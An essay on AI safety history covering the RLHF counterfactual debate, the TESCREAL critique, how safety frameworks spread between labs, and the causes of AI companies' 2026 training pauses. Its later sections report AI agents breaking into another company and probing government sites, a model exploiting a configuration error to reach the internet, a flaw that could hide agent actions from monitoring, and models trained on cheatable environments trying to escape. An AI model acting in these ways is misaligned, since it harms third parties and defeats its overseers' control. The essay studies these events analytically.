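The argument about RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is narrower. In the usual version of this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

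If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73 per cent. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he saw RLHF as a first step towards harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't easily judge. Critics say RLHF also made language models much easier to sell, and so attracted money to the whole field.

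In a footnote, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those four years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of four years is about three to seven days. The estimate covers both RLHF and his part in OpenAI's early work on training language models.

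Paul Christiano thought RLHF research had only a small effect on the pace of AI development, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF once it was worth the trouble. Oliver Habryka argued in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

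Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was estimating total AI investment at $200–500 billion, including spending inside large companies. An extra $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of that total, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He estimated that ChatGPT's release would bring powerful AI one to four weeks sooner. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into general AI than most AI investment did.

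Christiano had also complained that if Habryka gave so much credit to every comparable event, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later noticed that this was not quite right, because with independent causes it is the squares of the effects that add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

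The disagreement about RLHF itself is harder to settle. Of OpenAI's earlier models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, only the second was trained with full RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. He credited ChatGPT's success more to its free, convenient chat window and to most people not having realised how good language models had become than to RLHF.

This comparison isn't a very clean ablation. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, so both models learned from human judgements. A commenter under Christiano's post also noted that OpenAI had warned that its models might use different training data. Neither model shows what a company would have built without any research on human feedback.

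Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided another imperfect test in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable, relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A commenter under Christiano's post answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Another comment suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but be much better at preventing terrible ones. This would explain why ordinary test scores understated RLHF's value to a company worried about its reputation.

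Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's circle. DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out, but Irving was a senior author. The best evidence that RLHF would have arrived anyway would be a project with a known date at a company whose researchers had not worked with people from the safety movement.

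One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that even if RLHF did speed up AI, the harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is sound, but timing affects the harms as well as the benefits. If his work brought RLHF forward by two years, safety researchers got two more years to study it and companies got two more years to sell it. Any comparison of the benefits and harms has to assume the same number of years for both.

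The estimates in this argument range from days to years, mainly because they remove very different things.

| What we remove | Source of the guess | How much sooner powerful AI comes because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Nine months of competition from Anthropic | A critic on LessWrong | 3 to 5 months |
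| Safety-minded people's work at OpenAI | A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant | 6 months to 3 years |
| The movement as a whole | A participant in the discussion with Habryka | About 5 years |

These estimates are all guesses by people who followed events closely, and none comes from a tested model. Christiano could be right that his own effect was only a few days even if the movement's was several years. One commenter who had worked on RLHF thought the better argument against the movement was that its members had helped train language models in the first place.

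Christiano thinks technology depends more on fundamentals, and he thinks Habryka sees it as more random and contingent. Someone who believes in fundamentals will expect a replacement for almost any person or product. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought can produce counterfactuals to support itself. Virmajoki is less troubled, and would list the histories that each theory allows instead of choosing one.

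### The TESCREAL thesis

Habryka thinks sincere warnings had bad consequences. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader accusation. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Torres is a philosopher. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

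Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive towards AGI comes from the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which they trace to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those properly. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

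The founding of DeepMind supports part of this thesis. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute, and DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the institute's conference on the singularity (a predicted point at which AI improves beyond human control). Evidence of contact and funding is much stronger than a resemblance between two people's opinions.

The connection with eugenics is real but older. Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. This shows where the word came from, but to show that eugenics influenced a decision at OpenAI, we would need evidence that somebody there absorbed ideas from that tradition and chose differently because of them.

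Shared vocabulary doesn't prove influence. Two people may both talk about AGI or the future of humanity because they read the same news or investors like such language. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper's definitions, notes that many people in AI are unaware of their proximity to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race. An idea can affect people who don't know where it came from, but then a historian has to find another route for its influence, such as a funder or manager who did know.

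The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on large training runs, while Altman has raised billions of dollars to pay for them. Beliefs that both men share can't explain why one builds AI and the other tries to stop it, but they could explain why both thought AGI was possible when most researchers considered it a distant or foolish goal.

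Others wanted to build general AI before most of these movements existed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were trying to build a general problem solver in the 1950s. More recently, Meta and DeepSeek have named AGI as their goal, although by then OpenAI had shown that pursuing it could make a company famous. Time describes Gebru's research as covering the ideological roots of "some of the technologists" trying to build AGI, a claim that is easier to defend than one about the whole industry.

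### When an idea changes a decision

People often give noble reasons for things they would have done anyway. When Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that somebody other than Google should develop AI first, he may have been worried about AI, or he may have wanted Musk's money and known what worried him. The email is about equally likely under both explanations, so it barely helps us decide between them. Altman's blog post from that February is better evidence, because he published it before he asked Musk for anything.

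Even better evidence would be records showing that a lab's leaders had preferred a profitable project, heard an argument about AI risk and then chosen something else. This would be hard to explain if they cared only about money. Amodei's interest in language models comes fairly close, since he told Hao in 2019, well before ChatGPT made them profitable, that he wanted to use them to study human values. But he also had ordinary research reasons to choose language models, because OpenAI's robotics work was slow and expensive and its first GPT model had shown promise.

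Comparing similar people would help to separate these explanations. Safety organisations have run training programmes with more applicants than places, so a researcher could compare the applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be alike in most other ways. If more of the first group later joined frontier labs, the programmes probably caused the difference. This would measure the whole effect of attending, including the contacts people made, so it would not isolate the effect of the ideas.

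A justification can also become a cause when other people believe it. A founder might talk about safety only to attract staff, but if good engineers joined for that reason and would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the idea still changed what the company could do. Historians should therefore look at employees' letters and job offers as well as the founder's motives.

What people do when they stop believing an idea can also suggest whether it had influenced them. Habryka gave up an office he had worked hard to build after he came to doubt that helping the movement grow was good for the world, which suggests that the belief had influenced him. But his colleague Ben Pace also gave practical reasons, including the time he spent travelling between two sites. Even with both men's explanations from the same month, we can't be sure that Habryka's doubts alone would have closed the office.

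## What changed the safety practices of AI companies

It can be hard to establish why a company changed its safety practices, but dates can rule out some explanations. An event can't have caused a decision that the company had already made. This timing test is a hoop test, which means that a proposed cause must pass it to remain plausible, but one that passes may still have had no effect. The test also can't rule out the expectation of an event as a cause, because a company that foresees a lawsuit may change its behaviour months before anyone sues.

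### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy tying its safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy focused on catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

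When it announced the policy, Anthropic hoped that other labs would adopt the same standard and create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more careful. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) claimed some success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Anthropic stated this hope before it knew the result, so it didn't invent the theory afterwards. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have adopted their frameworks for other reasons.

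| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly propose testing models for extreme risks |
| September 2023 | The British technology secretary asks leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals, a non-profit, publishes a general guide to "responsible scaling policies" |
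| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is writing a "risk-informed development policy" |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain holds the summit at Bletchley Park |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |

At least three explanations fit the fact that Anthropic came first. They make different predictions about the timing and wording of the later documents.

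| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals imitated Anthropic | Soon after September 2023, whether or not a summit was near | Anthropic's terms, or a deliberate departure from them |
| Governments put pressure on companies | Just before summits and deadlines | Officials' terms |
| Companies drew on the same outside researchers | Several similar documents close together, some begun before Anthropic's appeared | A shared structure under different names |

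OpenAI announced its plans five weeks after Anthropic's policy and a week before the British summit, so the timing is consistent with both imitation and government pressure. Its choice of name is more informative. In its reply to the British government, OpenAI said it was avoiding the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model can become much more capable without an increase in scale. OpenAI therefore knew about the idea when it named its own version.

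OpenAI could have learned the idea of a responsible scaling policy from ARC Evals (now METR) rather than from Anthropic. ARC Evals had already tested models from both companies, and it published its own guide to these policies, under the same name, a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. It could hardly have conceived and written the guide in that week, so ARC Evals and Anthropic had probably been developing the idea at the same time, and perhaps together. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had also made the central proposal, which was to let the results of dangerous-capability tests decide whether to continue training or release a model.

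The case that Google DeepMind imitated Anthropic is weaker. DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul summit. It described the framework as informed by a broader conversation about "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase. DeepMind had presumably been working on the framework for months, so the summit may have affected only the date of publication.

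In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs early that month. The government deadline explains this far better than imitation of Anthropic's policy from 17 months earlier. But the companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. That resembles Anthropic's pledge to pause, so Anthropic may have influenced rivals indirectly, through what governments asked of them.

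The British government's request is unlikely to have prompted Anthropic's policy, because the two came in the same month and the policy must have taken longer than that to write. In its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it published the policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would probably still have published its guide and Britain would still have held its summit. The first company framework might have come a few months later, and the four published in February 2025 might still have appeared that month. Anthropic's clearest contribution was to show that a commercial lab would adopt such a policy. That could have affected how strict later policies were, an effect that measuring only the delay would miss.

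Amodei has described how good practices might spread. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies "become much more interested". But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite the practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its importance in recruiting. Five weeks also seems a short time for this process to have produced OpenAI's announcement. Records of what candidates told OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 would be a good test, but nobody has published any.

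Imitation has since become harder to detect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once the law requires a framework, a company that publishes one may be obeying the law rather than copying other companies.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three main reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

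Other statements emphasize rivals more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the reasons included "heightened competition".

Competition was probably a but-for cause of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. A pause of unknown length might have lost Anthropic its position at the frontier, whereas without rivals it could have waited until somebody invented the missing safeguard. The difficulty of the safeguards was probably also a but-for cause. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, which it said it could afford, as we would expect if cost was the main problem.

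*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The original exception was much narrower, allowing Anthropic to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Competition had been weakening the pledge for some time before Anthropic dropped it. By October 2024 the policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

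OpenAI added a similar exception for rivals' behaviour to its framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic did. If the order of publication in 2023 is evidence that Anthropic's safeguards spread, the order here may be evidence that its exceptions spread too. But the companies faced the same pressures in both cases, so the order of publication alone can't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

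Anthropic is not known to have stopped training a model because of the pledge. Within six months of dropping the pledge, it suspended some of its training, and in the autumn it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. A historian who had read only the policy would have expected such interruptions while the pledge was in force rather than afterward.

### Why the companies paused work

People have offered several explanations for the pauses of 2026. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test, and Anthropic then found similar incidents of its own. On 28 July employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers and regulators were also asking questions. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

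| Change in practice | When it began | Too late to have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April | The July disclosures, the letter, the essay |
| OpenAI halts some research runs that use tools | About 20 July | The letter, the essay |
| Anthropic starts reviewing old security tests | 23 July | The letter, the essay |
| Anthropic pauses external cyber evaluations and some training | After the incidents, before 31 August | The essay |
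| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Probably by 4 August | The essay |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About 20 September | Its disclosures of 25 September |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Decided before 26 October | California's lawsuit in November |

Anthropic was already slowing some of its work in the spring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that flaws in reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, were appearing faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. The July incidents therefore can't explain all of Anthropic's caution in 2026, though the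 company described these earlier measures only after the incidents had embarrassed it.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar of Texas. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The admission is believable because it reflects badly on Anthropic, whose earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI clearly improved Anthropic's safety practices in this case, though by admitting a failure rather than by setting a good example.

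Anthropic says only that it halted its external cyber evaluations after the incidents. Some accounts may date the halt to 23 July, which is actually the date of the review. Amodei's essay can't have caused the halt, because Anthropic had already described it on 31 August. The letter might have come before the halt, but its signatories wanted companies and governments to coordinate. Anthropic instead stopped particular tests and then worked on the monitoring and isolation that had failed in the incidents, so the incidents are a much more likely cause.

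OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It was published on 18 August and describes a two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before.

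That conclusion probably came too late to have caused the pause, although worrying test results may have arrived a few days earlier. The conclusion could still have made OpenAI extend other restrictions, such as the hold on its largest planned training run, which lasted until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The two-week pause may have begun before or after 28 July, so the dates don't rule out the letter as a cause. However, OpenAI's first halts came "immediately following" the incident, so the later ones were probably part of the same response.

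Outrage at OpenAI's disclosures about its agents can't have caused the company's September training pause, which began about five days earlier. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to stop hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites that summer. But the company later said that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at about 20 September, the day a research model gained limited access to the internet. The outrage may still have affected when OpenAI announced the pause.

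Amodei's essay appeared eight days before the September pause, and Altman had publicly agreed with it. The essay may have made pausing easier, because rivals and investors were already discussing slowdowns. But OpenAI had responded in much the same way in July, before the essay was published. This suggests that losing control of its agents was enough on its own to make the company stop work.

Legal and political pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen lawsuits and hearings as soon as they learned of the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. That is some evidence that the White House did not order the delay, but OpenAI could still have chosen to delay in order to avoid such an order.

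The evidence that political pressure mattered is stronger for another change. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. The company said this supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other firms had signed in September (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the statement). But before it signed the Accord, OpenAI had already promised to match Anthropic's offer to let in outside evaluators, so competition for a good reputation may also have mattered.

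### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted better protection for the model's parameters and better alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents".

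All of the suspected causes of the summer pauses had happened by then, so their dates can't help us choose among them. But Anthropic had written in August that the July incidents made better cybersecurity even more urgent than it had believed. Those incidents probably helped raise the standard that Amodei said the company was trying to meet, even if no new incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic had already described the delay to investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to the business. The stated reason was to protect the model from theft. Anthropic therefore can't have invented the delay for the essay, or in response to the lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November. However, the company was preparing to sell shares when it decided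 on the delay, and could have had its reputation in mind.

No outsider saw the original schedule, as the newsletter points out, and the model might have been late anyway because of problems with chips, data or staff. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the schedule probably did change, but a company can tell the truth about a delay and still omit one of the reasons for it.

If the six-week delay was entirely voluntary, it was expensive, because a leading model typically stays ahead for only slightly longer than that. But the company kept selling new products, and released new versions of two models on 9 November.

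Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stopped altogether by the end of November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could still be fixed, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The companies confirmed only specific measures. OpenAI released two new models on 17 November, the day before it published an account of its earlier pauses, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

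OpenAI has also asked the leading labs to agree on shared limits, so that cautious companies don't lose business to reckless ones. Such limits would work like a fine or quota that applies to everyone in a fishery. If an agreement led to longer pauses than any company had managed alone, that would be good evidence that competition had kept the earlier pauses short.

### Checking what companies say

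A company that pauses its work may have several true reasons and can choose which to give. OpenAI could mention its new model's abilities as well as its loss of control over an older one, and Anthropic could emphasise theft to investors and alignment to the public. Historians therefore need records made before the announcement, such as training schedules, logs of chip use and messages between managers. California's lawsuit may make some of these public, though probably more that show recklessness than care.

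Even a company that reports its motives honestly may be mistaken about its practices. In February 2026 Anthropic counted its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, in use since May 2025, as a success of its policy. But the blocking filters did not run on some conversations with contractors for eleven months, ending in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was therefore open when Anthropic made this claim, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company hadn't noticed it. The policy had led Anthropic to build the filters but didn't ensure that they were always on.

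OpenAI's repairs also had limits. In August the company described new controls meant to prevent a single compromised system from giving a model internet access. A month later a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI was still introducing the controls, so they may not have covered that model. In October METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the evaluators had not verified this (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

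The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions. A company that had not done such a review would report fewer incidents and might be more dangerous. It would be fairer to give models from before and after a change in safety practices the same tasks, with the same monitoring, and count how often each one broke the rules.

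OpenAI did something like this with a simulated version of the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. The result also doesn't show which change in Astra's training caused the improvement.

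Anthropic tested one cause more directly by training a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before that training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is strong evidence that training on such flawed environments can make a model more dangerous, and therefore that the repairs Anthropic began in April were worth making. But the flawed environments were more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment can't show how much safer Anthropic's ordinary models became when it removed them. The company's usual pre-release checks had also not detected misalignment as severe as that behind the summer's incidents.
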